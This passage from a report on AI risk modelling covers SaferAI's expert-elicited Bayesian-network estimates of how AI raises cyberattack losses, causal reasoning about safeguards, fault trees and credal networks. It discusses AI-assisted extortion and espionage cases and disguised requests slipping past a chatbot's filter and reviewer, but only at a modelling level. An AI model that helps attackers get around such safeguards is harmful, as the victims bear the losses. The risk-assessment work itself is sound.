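The team tested this substitute on the ransomware scenario. For probabilities, the simulated experts' answers were on average within 6% of the human experts' answers, and never more than 15% away. For amounts, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' answers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates.

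The agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it looks, because both groups knew the baseline values, and answers close to a shared baseline are also close to one another. The simulated experts gave less varied answers than the human experts, and sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI system. The human experts made mistakes too. One apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was only a third of it, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

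For the AI systems of 2025, the human and simulated answers also rested on somewhat different assumptions. The human answers assumed a system whose hardest solved Cybench task had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes, while the simulated answers assumed a 43-minute task. But the human estimates were also much higher than the simulated ones for an AI system that could solve the hardest tasks used, and in that case both groups considered the same tasks. The researchers acknowledge that the increases for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

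### Turning answers into a distribution

SaferAI turns each expert's answer into a probability distribution. For probabilities it uses the Beta distribution, which always lies between 0 and 1. For amounts it uses a related distribution called PERT, whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If an expert's distribution for the number of attackers runs from 5 to 45 and peaks at 10, the mean is (5 + 4 × 10 + 45) / 6 = 15. The high upper limit raises the mean to 50% above the most likely value.

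A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the distributions by repeated random sampling. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values to get an annual loss. The results of many runs form a distribution of possible losses.

### The estimated uplift

The table shows how the expected annual loss changes from the baseline when attackers have full access to the best AI of October 2025. SaferAI advises against using the exact figures for decisions, so the direction of each change is more informative than its size.

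| Attacker | Scenario | Change in expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Email fraud against businesses | Rises the most of all nine |
| Very small criminal group | Data theft and extortion | Rises, with more attacks but no better success rate |
| Very small criminal group | Theft and sale of login details | Rises |
| Professional criminals | Overloading a company's online services | Rises |
| Professional criminals | Ransomware, small firm | Rises, with more attackers |
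| Professional criminals | Ransomware, large firm | Falls |
| State-level group | Sabotage of smaller infrastructure | Rises |
| State-level group | Sabotage of larger infrastructure | Rises |
| Top state agency | Espionage | Falls, with all four quantities lower |

The expected loss rises further for AI that can solve the hardest benchmark tasks. In the case of larger infrastructure, for example, the simulated experts thought that 2025's AI could not yet help with the most sophisticated parts of an attack, but that this more capable AI probably could.

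The team compared the logarithms of the factors by which each quantity grew to see which contributed most. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers, raised the success rate by half, raised the damage by a fifth and did not change the number of attacks per attacker, the loss would grow 3.6 times. The number of attackers would account for ln 2 / ln 3.6, or 54%, of this growth. No single quantity dominated across the nine scenarios, and attacks per attacker never contributed the most.

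The estimates are very uncertain. For ransomware against small firms, the middle 90% of the simulated experts' estimates for the AI of 2025 runs from about $9 million to $1.75 billion a year, a factor of nearly 200. The human experts' distribution is even more lopsided.

The two decreases in the table are weak evidence that AI makes these attackers less dangerous. Some of the simulated experts argued that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which can lower the mean even when they expect AI to help. Suppose the baseline distribution for the number of attackers is the one above, with a most likely value of 10 and a mean of 15. A simulated expert who expects slightly more attackers might give a lowest value of 8, a most likely value of 11 and a highest value of 14. The most likely value rises by 1,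 but the mean falls to 11.

### Would an event tree do the same job?

An event tree could produce the results SaferAI reports equally well. The analyst would draw one branch for each step and multiply the probabilities along the path to a successful attack, which would give the same probability as the network. The same Monte Carlo simulation could supply the step probabilities, the number of attacks and the damage.

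The network also can't do much of what makes Bayesian networks useful. The experts supplied only the probabilities needed to calculate the overall chance of success, so if investigators learned that an attack had succeeded at one step, they could not use the network to work out how likely it was to have succeeded at another. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges this limitation.

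The benchmark nodes are more useful. An analyst who isn't sure how capable an AI system is can spread probability over several benchmark results, each of which changes many quantities at once. With an event tree, the analyst would have to run the calculation for each result and average the outputs. But SaferAI fixes each of the two benchmarks at a single result in its reported estimates, so the nodes mainly select which set of expert answers to use.

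### Why correlated abilities matter

An AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Suppose an attack has eight steps and the AI is equally likely to be strong, in which case each step succeeds with probability 0.9, or weak, in which case each succeeds with probability 0.3. The attack succeeds with probability

(0.9⁸ + 0.3⁸) / 2 = 0.215.

Each step taken separately succeeds with probability 0.6. Multiplying eight of these gives 0.6⁸ = 0.017, which is about 13 times too low.

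A network with a parent node for the AI's ability gives the right answer. An event tree does too, if each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps. Every success is evidence that the AI is strong, so the probability that the next step succeeds rises from 0.6 to 0.75, then to 0.84, and approaches 0.9.

SaferAI asks experts for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded. This works if the experts assume that all the earlier steps succeeded too. If they consider only the previous step, they will answer 0.75 every time, and the probability of the whole attack will come out as 0.6 × 0.75⁷ = 0.080. The two versions of the question are equivalent only if success at one step guarantees that all the earlier ones succeeded. The team argues that they are equivalent because an attack needs every step to succeed, but it also notes that tactics can occur in different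 orders.

Holding the benchmark result fixed removes some of this correlation, because it reduces uncertainty about the AI's ability. But two systems with the same score can still differ in skills that the benchmarks don't test. The experts' errors can also be correlated. An expert who underestimates how much AI helps attackers get into a network will probably also underestimate how much it helps them once inside.

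Such correlations add up quickly. The ten quantities in the ransomware model form 45 pairs. Suppose that n quantities each have an uncertainty of σ on a logarithmic scale, that each follows a bell curve on that scale, and that every pair has a correlation of ρ. The logarithm of their product is a sum, and each pair adds 2ρσ² to the variance of that sum. The mean of the product depends on half the variance, so treating the quantities as independent makes the mean too low by a factor of

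e^(ρσ² × n(n − 1)/2),

where n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. If σ is 0.3 (an uncertainty of roughly a third either way) and ρ is also 0.3, the factor is 1.3 for five quantities but 3.4 for ten. The effect is smaller for steps that are already almost certain to succeed, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Negative correlations have the opposite effect. If AI attracts many new attackers but most of them are unskilled, multiplying the separate estimates will make the risk look too high.

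SaferAI's sampling captures some of these correlations. Each run uses only one expert's answers, so the answers of an expert who expects large increases everywhere are never mixed with those of one who expects none. The Analytica model of Carlsmith's argument lost these correlations because it treated each reviewer's answers as independent. But SaferAI's experts gave a separate range for each quantity and did not indicate how their errors might be related. Asking for 45 correlations at each of five levels of AI ability would have added 225 questions to a study that already took weeks or months of the experts' time.

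### A network for deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

AI companies publish thresholds at which they promise extra precautions, but often define them with words such as "significantly" that are hard to measure. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose breaking such a threshold down into the nodes of a Bayesian network. In their example, an AI model crosses the threshold if it changes attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or if it rapidly or dramatically changes the threats defenders face. They divide this threshold into six areas, including reconnaissance, credential theft and social engineering. Within social engineering, they develop the network in detail for phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain information or access.

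The nodes on the attacking side include how well the AI writes, how believable the message is and what kind of attacker is involved. The nodes on the defending side are email filtering, how often defences detect an attack and how quickly defenders adapt. The final node is whether an employee opens the malicious email. The defence nodes are an important difference from SaferAI's models, which don't represent how defenders respond to AI. Jackson and colleagues suggest using tests of filters, studies of staff training and data on how long organisations take to contain an attack to inform these nodes.

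They describe the network as illustrative and do not calculate whether any AI model has crossed the threshold, but some of the evidence they cite is real. In an experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of recipients clicked on links in fully automated AI messages, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing and about the same share as for messages by human experts. In the same study, a language model detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

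Turning such results into a network also requires considering whether they depend on each other. If the detector's 2.75% miss rate and the 54% click rate were independent, about 1.5% of AI messages would get through and deceive someone. But a well-written message may be more likely both to get past the detector and to deceive the reader. Suppose half the messages are polished and half are crude. The detector misses 5% of the polished ones and 0.5% of the crude ones, and people click on 90% and 18% respectively. The averages are still 2.75% and 54%, but now 2.3% of messages get through and deceive someone. A network can represent this with arrows from the quality of the writing to both the filter and the employee. The split into polished and crude messages is invented, and a team building a real network would have to measure it.

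Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for converting test results into probabilities. A network also can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a regulator set the limit at an expected loss of $1 billion a year from ransomware against small firms. SaferAI's simulated experts put 5% of their distribution for 2025 AI above $1.75 billion, which implies at least a 5% chance that it exceeds the limit. The regulator would still have to decide how sure it must be before treating the limit as crossed.

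### Comparing the two proposals

Without historical data, a Bayesian network needs expert judgement just as much as a Monte Carlo simulation does. SaferAI runs a Monte Carlo simulation inside a Bayesian network, using distributions provided by experts. This shows that Jackson and colleagues contrast the two methods too sharply. They prefer Bayesian networks partly because they think simulation typically needs established historical data, while networks can cope with scarce data.

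The choice is between a simple model with a complete set of numbers and a more realistic one that still lacks most of its numbers. The expert workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* did not settle which is better. The paper criticizes treating parameters as independent, which is an argument against SaferAI's simple structure, but the participants' doubts about extra complexity are also a reason not to fill in a large phishing network.

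A reasonable compromise would be to keep SaferAI's attack steps and add two nodes, one for the AI's general ability and one for the main defences. These nodes would represent conditions that affect several steps at once, without requiring experts to estimate the correlation between every pair of steps.

### What newer AI models change

SaferAI's estimates for "state of the art" AI describe systems available by October 2025, and some of the evidence was already old by then. The public BountyBench results did not include the newest models, so the team used o3. AI models released in 2026 are considerably better at cyberattacks, so the estimates for AI that can solve the hardest benchmark tasks are probably a better guide to today's risk.

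These estimates are also less certain, because the experts were imagining abilities that no AI system had yet shown. Once an AI system can solve the hardest task in the model, the network's risk estimate stays the same even if the system becomes more capable. SaferAI would need harder benchmarks and a new round of expert estimates to estimate how risk differs between such systems.

Jackson and colleagues cite two cases from Anthropic's 2025 reports that suggest some of the old estimates were too low. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI agent to run an extortion campaign against 17 organisations in a month. By comparison, in SaferAI's baseline for ransomware, a professional group of about ten people succeeds roughly 13 times a year. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign, whereas the simulated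 experts had expected AI to hinder top state agencies slightly.

Anthropic reported these cases because they were unusual, so they cannot be used to estimate an average rate. The state-sponsored group also may not belong in SaferAI's highest category of attacker. But the cases are good reasons to ask experts again how many attacks one person can launch and how much AI helps with espionage.

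## Can a risk network say what a safeguard would change?

A Bayesian network can predict what a safeguard would change if its arrows run from cause to effect and the analyst models adding the safeguard as an intervention. Analysts can easily make the mistake of conditioning on the safeguard instead, which means looking up how often harm occurs where it is already in place. Companies tend to install safeguards where they expect trouble, so a safeguard's presence is also a sign of danger. Conditioning mixes that association with the safeguard's own effect, while intervening separates them.

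### A safeguard that looks harmful

Suppose a company has 10,000 deployments of an AI model, for different customers and purposes. The risk is high in 30% of them, for example because the model can make payments. A person has to approve the model's actions in 80% of the high-risk deployments and 20% of the others. This safeguard halves the rate of harm in both groups. All the numbers are invented.

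| Deployments | Safeguard | Number | Cases of harm | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | present | 2,400 | 240 | 0.10 |
| High-risk | absent | 600 | 120 | 0.20 |
| Other | present | 1,400 | 14 | 0.01 |
| Other | absent | 5,600 | 112 | 0.02 |
| All | present | 3,800 | 254 | 0.067 |
| All | absent | 6,200 | 232 | 0.037 |

The last two rows make the safeguard look harmful, although it helps in every kind of deployment. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If an analyst enters "safeguard present" as an observation, the network will correctly return 0.067. An insurer who knew nothing else about a deployment should charge more if it had the safeguard, because the probability that it is high-risk is then 0.63 instead of 0.30. But removing the safeguard would not make any deployment safer.

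### Deleting the arrows into the safeguard

The network for this example has three nodes. Arrows run from deployment risk to the safeguard and to harm, and from the safeguard to harm. Writing r for the deployment risk, s for the safeguard and h for harm, the usual formula is

P(r, s, h) = P(r) × P(s | r) × P(h | r, s).

The middle factor describes how the company currently decides where to use the safeguard. If a new rule requires it everywhere, the deployment risk no longer affects that decision. The analyst therefore deletes the arrow from deployment risk to the safeguard, drops the middle factor, and sets s to "present" in what remains:

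P(r, h | do(s)) = P(r) × P(h | r, s).

Ruiz-Tagle, Lopez-Droguett and Groth (2022), in *A novel probabilistic approach to counterfactual reasoning in system safety*, give the general version, known as the truncated factorisation. It omits the factor for whichever variable the analyst sets and keeps all the others. Adding up over the levels of deployment risk gives the adjustment formula:

P(h | do(s)) = Σ P(r) × P(h | r, s).

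With the safeguard everywhere, the probability of harm is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.037. With the safeguard nowhere, it is 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.074. The safeguard therefore halves the risk. (It is a coincidence that 0.037 is also, after rounding, the rate for deployments that lack the safeguard today.)

Conditioning uses the same sum, except that P(r | s) replaces P(r). For deployments with the safeguard, this gives 0.63 × 0.10 + 0.37 × 0.01 = 0.067. The two calculations use the same rates of harm within each group and differ only in how they weight the groups.

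A larger network may contain several variables that affect both the safeguard and the harm. Under Pearl's back-door rule, the variables an analyst adjusts for must block every route between safeguard and harm that starts with an arrow *into* the safeguard, and must not include anything the safeguard affects. Suppose the approval step works only by reducing the number of harmful actions the model takes. An analyst who compared deployments with equal numbers of these actions would find no effect, because the comparison holds fixed the number that the step reduces.

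### If nobody recorded the deployment risk

Without a record of deployment risk, the company would have only the last two rows of the table. Those rows fit a safeguard that halves the risk as well as they fit one that nearly doubles it in deployments that are all alike. More records of the same kind would not show which is true.

The records set only very wide limits. The 3,800 deployments with the safeguard had 254 cases of harm, and nobody knows how many of the other 6,200 would have led to harm with it. If every deployment had the safeguard, the total could therefore be anything from 254 to 6,454, which puts the probability of harm between 0.025 and 0.645. If none had it, the same reasoning gives a range from 0.023 to 0.403.

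Adjusting for a rough record of deployment risk may not be enough. Suppose staff labelled each deployment as high-risk or not, and correctly labelled 80% of the high-risk deployments and 80% of the others, both with and without the safeguard. Adjusting for the label instead of the true risk gives 0.057 with the safeguard and 0.043 without, so the safeguard still looks harmful. If 90% of the labels are right, the figures are 0.048 and 0.051, and the safeguard looks almost useless. An auditor should therefore ask whether the company adjusted for deployment risk and how accurately it measured that risk.

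The company could avoid the problem by choosing at random where to install the safeguard first. It would not have to measure deployment risk, because a random choice actually removes the arrow from deployment risk, while the formula removes it only in the calculation. With 1,000 deployments in each group, the company would expect about 37 cases of harm with the safeguard and 74 without.

### Root nodes and decision nodes

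Conditioning and intervening give the same answer when the safeguard is a root node, which is a node without parents. Its factor in the network's formula is then P(s), which isn't conditioned on any other variable. Conditioning on s divides the product by P(s), and intervening deletes P(s), so both leave the same product. If the company had assigned its safeguards at random, the last two rows of the table would have shown 0.037 and 0.074 without any adjustment.

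In a network converted from a fault tree, every basic event is a root node. An engineer can therefore set a basic event to "occurs" without asking which of the two calculations the software performs. This stops being safe as soon as someone adds a common cause, as the chatbot's filter shows. In the network with disguised requests, the filter has a parent. An analyst who wants to know what would happen if the filter were switched off has two ways to get a figure:

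- Conditioning on a miss by the filter gives 0.01 × 0.425 = 0.00425.
- Intervening to make the filter miss everything gives 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002.

A miss by the filter is evidence that the request was disguised, and the reviewer is more likely to miss answers to disguised requests. Switching the filter off doesn't change how many requests are disguised, so the reviewer's miss rate stays at 0.2. The risk of harm is therefore 0.002 without the filter and 0.000425 with it, so the filter prevents 79% of the harm, not the 90% that conditioning would give.

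A decision node in an influence diagram already stands for an intervention. The decision-maker sets its value, so it has no probability table that could carry information back to its parents. So P(x | d) in the expected-value formula for influence diagrams is the probability of outcome x after *doing* d.

An analyst can imitate a decision node in ordinary Bayesian network software by adding a root node for the company's policy, with an arrow to the safeguard. Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues mention this method in a footnote as an alternative to deleting arrows. The safeguard's table keeps its old entries of 0.8 and 0.2 under "current practice" and has whatever entries the policy requires under any other policy. Because the policy node is a root node, the analyst can find a policy's effect by conditioning on it.

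| Policy | Deployments with the safeguard | Cases of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 740 |
| Current practice | 3,800 | 486 |
| High-risk deployments only | 3,000 | 440 |
| Everywhere | 10,000 | 370 |

Compared with current practice, the high-risk-only policy would prevent 46 cases of harm while using 800 fewer safeguards. Extending that policy to every deployment would prevent another 70 cases but require 7,000 more safeguards. A company choosing between these policies would need to know what approval costs, and that cost belongs in the value node.

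### Interventions and accident investigations in engineering

Engineers were slow to use networks to predict the effects of actions. In *Exploiting the Capabilities of Bayesian Networks for Engineering Risk Assessment*, Ruiz-Tagle, Lopez Droguett and Groth (2021) distinguish this use from reasoning about associations, in which news of one event changes an analyst's belief about another. They found that risk analysts had used networks widely to reason about associations but had yet to explore using them to predict the effects of actions. In *Comparing the risk of third-party excavation damage between natural gas and hydrogen*, Ruiz-Tagle and Groth (2024) still described questions about associations as the most common kind in risk assessment.

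They mainly apply the method to damage that outside excavators cause to American gas pipelines. A dissertation on the same work, *Exploiting Causal Reasoning to Improve the Quantitative Risk Assessment of Engineering Systems*, reports that the method gave unbiased insight into the effect of new digging practices. Whether the insight is unbiased depends on the graph. If careful firms both train their staff and dig slowly, a network without a node for carefulness will count some of the benefit of slow digging as an effect of training, and deleting arrows won't correct the error.

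Accident investigators instead ask whether a safeguard would have changed the outcome of one past event. In July 2018 an excavator in Sun Prairie, Wisconsin, struck a gas main, and the explosion killed one person and injured eight. The digging company had not notified the state's hotline, though the law required it, and relied on markings made a month earlier for another firm. Federal investigators named the missing notification as the root cause. But the diggers claimed the old markings were wrong, which nobody could confirm or refute. If the markings were wrong, a new notification might have led to the same error.

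For such cases, Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues use a twin network, which contains two copies of the relevant part of the graph. The first copy holds the facts of the accident. In the second, the analyst deletes the arrows into the safeguard and sets it to the state it might have been in. The two copies share the background conditions, so the facts of the accident also affect the probabilities in the second copy.

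Suppose harm has occurred in one of the company's deployments that lacked the safeguard. The probability that this deployment was high-risk is 120/232 = 0.52. The twin network would then put the probability of harm with the safeguard at

0.52 × 0.10 + 0.48 × 0.01 = 0.057.

This is higher than the 0.037 for deployments in general, because the accident is evidence that this deployment was dangerous. But 0.057 still overstates the safeguard's effect, because the calculation redraws the day's chance events, including what the user happened to ask. If the safeguard halves the accident rate and never causes harm itself, half of the accidents would have happened anyway, so the probability that this one would still have happened is 0.5. Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues redraw the chance events deliberately, because they treat a past event as one of many ways that history could have gone, and they advise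 against basing recommendations on the figure alone. An investigator who has to decide whether a missing safeguard was to blame needs a more detailed model of how the safeguard works.

### Which arrows show causes?

*Causal Structural Modeling of Survey Questionnaires via a Bootstrapped Ordinal Bayesian Network* explains that reading a network's arrows as causal requires an extra assumption. Two networks can therefore assign the same probabilities to every observation but predict different effects for the same policy.

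DNV GL's drilling network has an arrow from crew competence to audit result. Suppose that 70% of crews are competent, and that 90% of competent crews and 30% of the others pass the audit. Then 87.5% of the crews that pass are competent (0.63/0.72). A modeller could reverse the arrow and choose probability tables that reproduce all these figures. But if the company ordered its auditors to pass everyone, the original network would correctly predict that 70% of crews were competent, while the reversed one would predict 87.5%. Programs that learn arrows from accident records often can't determine which direction is right.

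MTAIR contains both causal and purely evidential arrows. Its team explained in 2021 that an arrow means information about one node helps to estimate the probability of the next, and that the model as a whole isn't causal. The team included the causal arrows only because they help with the estimates. One of the model's inputs, by contrast, draws on analogies with human evolution, which may be evidence about how hard it is to build high-level machine intelligence but don't affect that difficulty.

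This matters because the team also hoped that a finished model would help people choose between approaches to AI safety. The software, Analytica, makes the mistake easy because it only calculates forwards, so typing a fixed value over a node's formula performs the same arithmetic as an intervention. The result predicts a policy's effect only if every arrow on the way from that node to the outcome is causal. Before using MTAIR to compare policies, someone would have to check each of those arrows and redraw the ones that represent only evidence.

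SaferAI's cyber models have a similar limitation at their benchmark nodes. An AI system's score on hacking exercises is evidence of what it could do for an attacker. The score node has no parents, so the software gives the same result for observing a low score as for setting one. But training a system to fail the exercises, without changing its other abilities, would not make cyberattacks rarer. The two results agree at any root node, but this is useful only if the arrows leaving the node are causal.

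### Reading a fault tree as a causal model

Fault trees are better suited to showing what a safeguard would change, because an engineer who draws one claims that the inputs of each gate cause its output. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) makes that claim precise. Its example is a lock in Utrecht that opens to let migrating fish through. Members of the public watch an underwater camera online and ring a virtual doorbell when they see a fish, and the lock's operator can watch the camera too. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act.

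Their translation gives every event in the tree a variable and every gate an equation:

- alert fails = public fails AND operator fails
- lock fails = electricity fails OR alert fails

The basic events get their values from outside the model. To intervene on an event, the analyst replaces its equation with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. When the public alone has failed to act, the lock still opens. But setting "alert fails" to true keeps the lock shut, whatever the operator does.

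Caltais and colleagues show that two trees with the same minimal cut sets can behave differently under this reading. An engineer could draw the lock's logic with an AND gate at the top and two OR gates below it, one for "electricity or public fails" and the other for "electricity or operator fails". The minimal cut sets are still failure of the electricity alone, and failure of the public and the operator together. With invented failure probabilities of 0.01 for the electricity, 0.1 for the public and 0.2 for the operator, the lock fails with probability 0.0298 in both trees.

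Suppose the engineer can prevent one of the intermediate events. In the original tree, preventing "alert fails" leaves the top event with a probability of 0.01, from the electricity. In the redrawn tree, preventing "electricity or public fails" reduces the probability to zero, since the top gate needs both of its inputs. The two trees contain different events to prevent, and a list of cut sets would not show this difference. Caltais and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the events in the middle of a tree stand for real subsystems that people can act on. They also suggest setting a gate to "fails" when none of its causes has occurred, to represent a cause that the analyst missed.

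Their paper covers which events caused a failure and leaves probabilities to future work. To calculate the top event's probability after an intervention, an analyst can convert the fault tree to a Bayesian network and apply the truncated factorisation. For event trees, according to *Causal Algebras on Chain Event Graphs with Informed Missingness for System Failure*, earlier researchers extended the back-door rule to chain event graphs, which are built from event trees.

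A theorem in the paper by Caltais and colleagues implies that, in a tree made only of AND and OR gates, preventing one event can never make another occur. Any safeguard that works by preventing an event in such a tree will therefore appear to help or, at worst, to do nothing. But a human reviewer may read less carefully after learning that a filter has already checked every answer, and the tree cannot show this effect.

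### When attackers and users adapt

The adjustment formula assumes that installing a safeguard directly changes only whether the safeguard is present. *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* calls an intervention that changes only its target "ideal". Downstream variables may still change, but only according to the existing probability tables. A valve on a gas pipe comes close to meeting this condition, but safeguards against misuse often don't, because people attempting misuse notice them and respond.

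The company's own staff may respond first. If they trust the new approval step, they may let the model handle payments for customers they would once have refused. If every deployment has the safeguard but the share of high-risk deployments grows from 30% to 60%, the probability of harm is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.064, rather than the 0.037 calculated from the formula. The probability exceeds today's average of 0.0486 once the high-risk share passes about 43%. Above about 71%, it would be higher than with no safeguards and the old mix of deployments.

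Attackers can make a safeguard look effective by moving to unprotected deployments. In the original table, protected high-risk deployments suffer half as much harm as unprotected ones. The safeguard may stop half of the attacks, or it may stop none while attackers choose deployments without it. If it stops none, protecting every deployment would leave attackers no unprotected ones to move to, and all 486 cases of harm could still occur instead of the 370 that the formula predicts. Recording the deployment risk perfectly would not show which explanation is right. Choosing at random which deployments to protect would not show it either, since attackers could avoid the protected ones in an experiment too.

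Jackson and colleagues make a related criticism of established cyber-risk frameworks, which assume human attackers whose characteristics stay fairly stable. A Bayesian network with fixed probability tables makes the same assumption about whatever the tables describe. The modeller can remove this assumption by adding a node for the attackers' response, with an arrow to it from the safeguard. An intervention on the safeguard deletes only the arrows into it, so this outgoing arrow remains and the predicted effect includes the attackers' response.

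The numbers for the new node can't be estimated from past records of unprepared attackers. The company could tell testers exactly how the safeguard works and pay them to spend several weeks trying to get around it. That would give a miss rate for attackers who persist, but not the number who would go elsewhere. To measure displacement, the company could choose some regions or product lines at random, protect all the deployments in those and none in the others, and compare the total harm in each group. The comparison would still leave out attackers who switched to another company's model.

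## What if nobody can justify a single probability?

An analyst who cannot defend a single probability can enter a range instead, which turns a Bayesian network into a credal network. *Thirty years of credal networks* (Mauá and Cozman, 2020) introduces the idea with an American intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". When asked for a number, the analysts who wrote the report gave odds ranging from 20/80 to 80/20. An average of 50% would have hidden their disagreement about whether an attack was likely. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes the same problem with AI, where one expert may say 15% and another 80%, a gap that would be unusual between weather forecasters. Modellers can also put a probability distribution over the possible probabilities, or build several models.

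### How a credal network works

A credal network has the same kind of graph as a Bayesian network, but each row of its tables contains a set of probability distributions, known as a credal set, instead of one distribution. For a yes-or-no variable, the set is usually an interval. For a variable with more states, the analyst can also use inequalities, such as "moderate harm is at least twice as likely as severe harm". *Credal networks* (Cozman, 2000) sets out a full theory of these networks.

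Picking one distribution from every row's set produces an ordinary Bayesian network. Under the most common interpretation, called the strong extension, the credal network represents all the Bayesian networks that can be produced this way. An event's lower probability is the lowest probability that any of these networks assigns to it, and its upper probability is the highest. Formally, the strong extension also includes weighted averages of these networks, but they don't change either bound.

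Suppose the chatbot company knows only that between 2% and 30% of requests are disguised. The other tables stay fixed, so both safeguards miss a harmful answer with probability 0.3575 if the request is disguised and 0.0075 if it isn't. Writing c for the disguised share, the probability that both miss is

0.3575c + 0.0075(1 − c) = 0.0075 + 0.35c.

The model still produces a harmful answer to one request in 100.

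| Disguised share | Both would miss | Harmful answer reaches a user | Disguised, given that harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0145 | 0.000145 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.1125 | 0.001125 | 0.95 |

Suppose the company will tolerate a probability of 0.0005, or 500 harmful answers per million requests. The estimates range from 145 to 1,125, so the model cannot show whether the company meets its limit. A Bayesian network with c fixed at 0.1 would have given a single estimate of 425, which is within the limit. The last column does show that disguised requests account for about half the harm or more wherever c lies in its range.

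The company needs to find out whether c is below (0.05 − 0.0075)/0.35, or about 0.121, because by the formula it then meets the limit. If staff examined 200 random requests and found ten disguised, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.5% to 9%, entirely below 12.1%. The staff would have to read the requests more carefully than the reviewer does, since disguise often fools the reviewer.

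### Ranges from tests and from experts

When test results exist, a common way to obtain a range is the imprecise Dirichlet model, which starts from a set of prior opinions instead of one. With its usual setting for a yes-or-no variable, it works as if there had been two further tests with unknown results. If the filter misses three of 20 harmful answers, the lower probability of a miss is 3/22 = 0.136 and the upper is 5/22 = 0.227. With 300 misses in 2,000 tests, the range shrinks to 0.150–0.151. The width of the range depends only on the number of tests, so it would be just as narrow if the tests looked nothing like real traffic.

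Experts can give ranges or comparisons instead of exact figures, and Mauá and Cozman argue that asking less of them makes the results more credible. But combining experts' estimates row by row can produce opinions that none of them holds. Suppose two experts agree that the filter misses 10% of harmful answers overall and that 10% of requests are disguised. One thinks disguise matters a lot, and estimates miss rates of 82% for disguised requests and 2% for others. The other estimates 19% and 9%.

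If each row can be chosen separately, 0.82 can be paired with 0.09, giving an overall miss rate of 16%, or 0.19 with 0.02, giving 4%. Both rates contradict the one fact the experts agree on. With separate rows, the probability of the top event ranges from 0.00015 to 0.00065. Choosing between the experts' whole tables narrows the range to 0.00025 to 0.00056. Credal networks allow both kinds of specification, but most of the literature assumes separate rows.

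### Wide ranges and slow calculations

Small ranges can combine into a large one. If c is 0.1 again but each of the six probabilities in the chatbot's network could be 20% higher or lower, the probability of the top event runs from 0.00018 to 0.00086. The upper end of each input's range is 1.5 times the lower end, while the upper end of the result's range is 4.7 times the lower end. The result reaches these extremes only if all six errors point in the same direction, and the network does not model how likely that is.

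Calculating the bounds can also be slow. Mauá and Cozman prove that, when each row's set has finitely many corners, the bounds always occur where every row takes a corner of its set. In the chatbot's case, this leaves 2⁶ = 64 Bayesian networks to check. The number grows very quickly with more states. If a node has two parents, all three variables have four states, and each row's set has four corners, there are 18 rows and 4¹⁸ networks to check, or about 69 billion.

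Faster methods exist for some networks. An algorithm called 2U computes exact bounds quickly if every variable has two states and the graph has no loops, even when the direction of the arrows is ignored. The chatbot's network has a loop because disguise is connected to the harm through both the filter and the reviewer. Any common cause of two safeguards against the same harm creates such a loop. With three or more states per variable, the problem is NP-hard even on a simple tree, where a Bayesian network would be easy to solve, so no known method can avoid very long calculations in the worst cases.

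A fault tree with only AND and OR gates needs no special software to handle probability ranges. Raising the probability of a basic event can never lower that of the top event, so if the basic events are independent, the analyst can find the top event's range by calculating the tree once with all the lower values and once with all the upper values.

### An offshore example

In *Robust data-driven human reliability analysis using credal networks*, Morais, Estrada-Lugo and colleagues (2021) studied floating oil platforms that release gas from their storage tanks to prevent overpressure. If the wind is weak or blows towards the equipment, the gas can trigger an emergency shutdown or catch fire. Operators have to check the conditions and decide whether to continue, with little help from automatic systems.

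Morais and colleagues took most of their probabilities from records of 238 major accidents in several industries. Many combinations of conditions never appeared in the records. For these, they used the range from 0 to 1 instead of a single probability. Some Bayesian network software would fill in 0.5, which looks like an estimate based on evidence.

| Event | Lower probability | Upper probability |
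|---|---|---|
| Operator fails to predict lightning | 0.034 | 0.04 |
| Operator makes a poor decision about whether to continue | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Emergency shutdown | 0.00006 | 0.134 |
| Fire | 0.00000008 | 0.00000057 |

The table for predicting lightning had no data in five of its 16 rows, yet the resulting range is narrow because those combinations of conditions are rare. The upper probability of an emergency shutdown is about 2,000 times the lower one, so a manager can learn almost nothing from the model about how often to expect a shutdown. The calculations took an average of 3.2 hours per node on a powerful workstation. Merging some nodes cut this to about 45 minutes and narrowed several ranges.

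These ranges cover only the empty rows. If a combination of conditions appeared in only one accident, and the operator made no error in it, the method would set the error probability to 0, whereas the imprecise Dirichlet model would give a range from 0 to 0.67. The records also describe only accidents, but Morais and colleagues interpret one result as meaning that operators misread the wind instruments 159 times in every 1,000 readings. That figure is the share of accidents that involved a missed observation, which is probably far higher than the error rate in routine work, and widening the ranges in the empty rows would not correct this problem.

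Nuclear engineers have tried similar methods. *Robust vulnerability analysis of nuclear facilities subject to external hazards* combines intervals with ordinary distributions to study how extreme weather could affect Sizewell B, a British power station. *Conversion of Fault Tree into Credal Network for Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Lye, Estrada Lugo and Patelli, 2019) starts from a nuclear plant's existing fault tree.

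### Choosing when the ranges overlap

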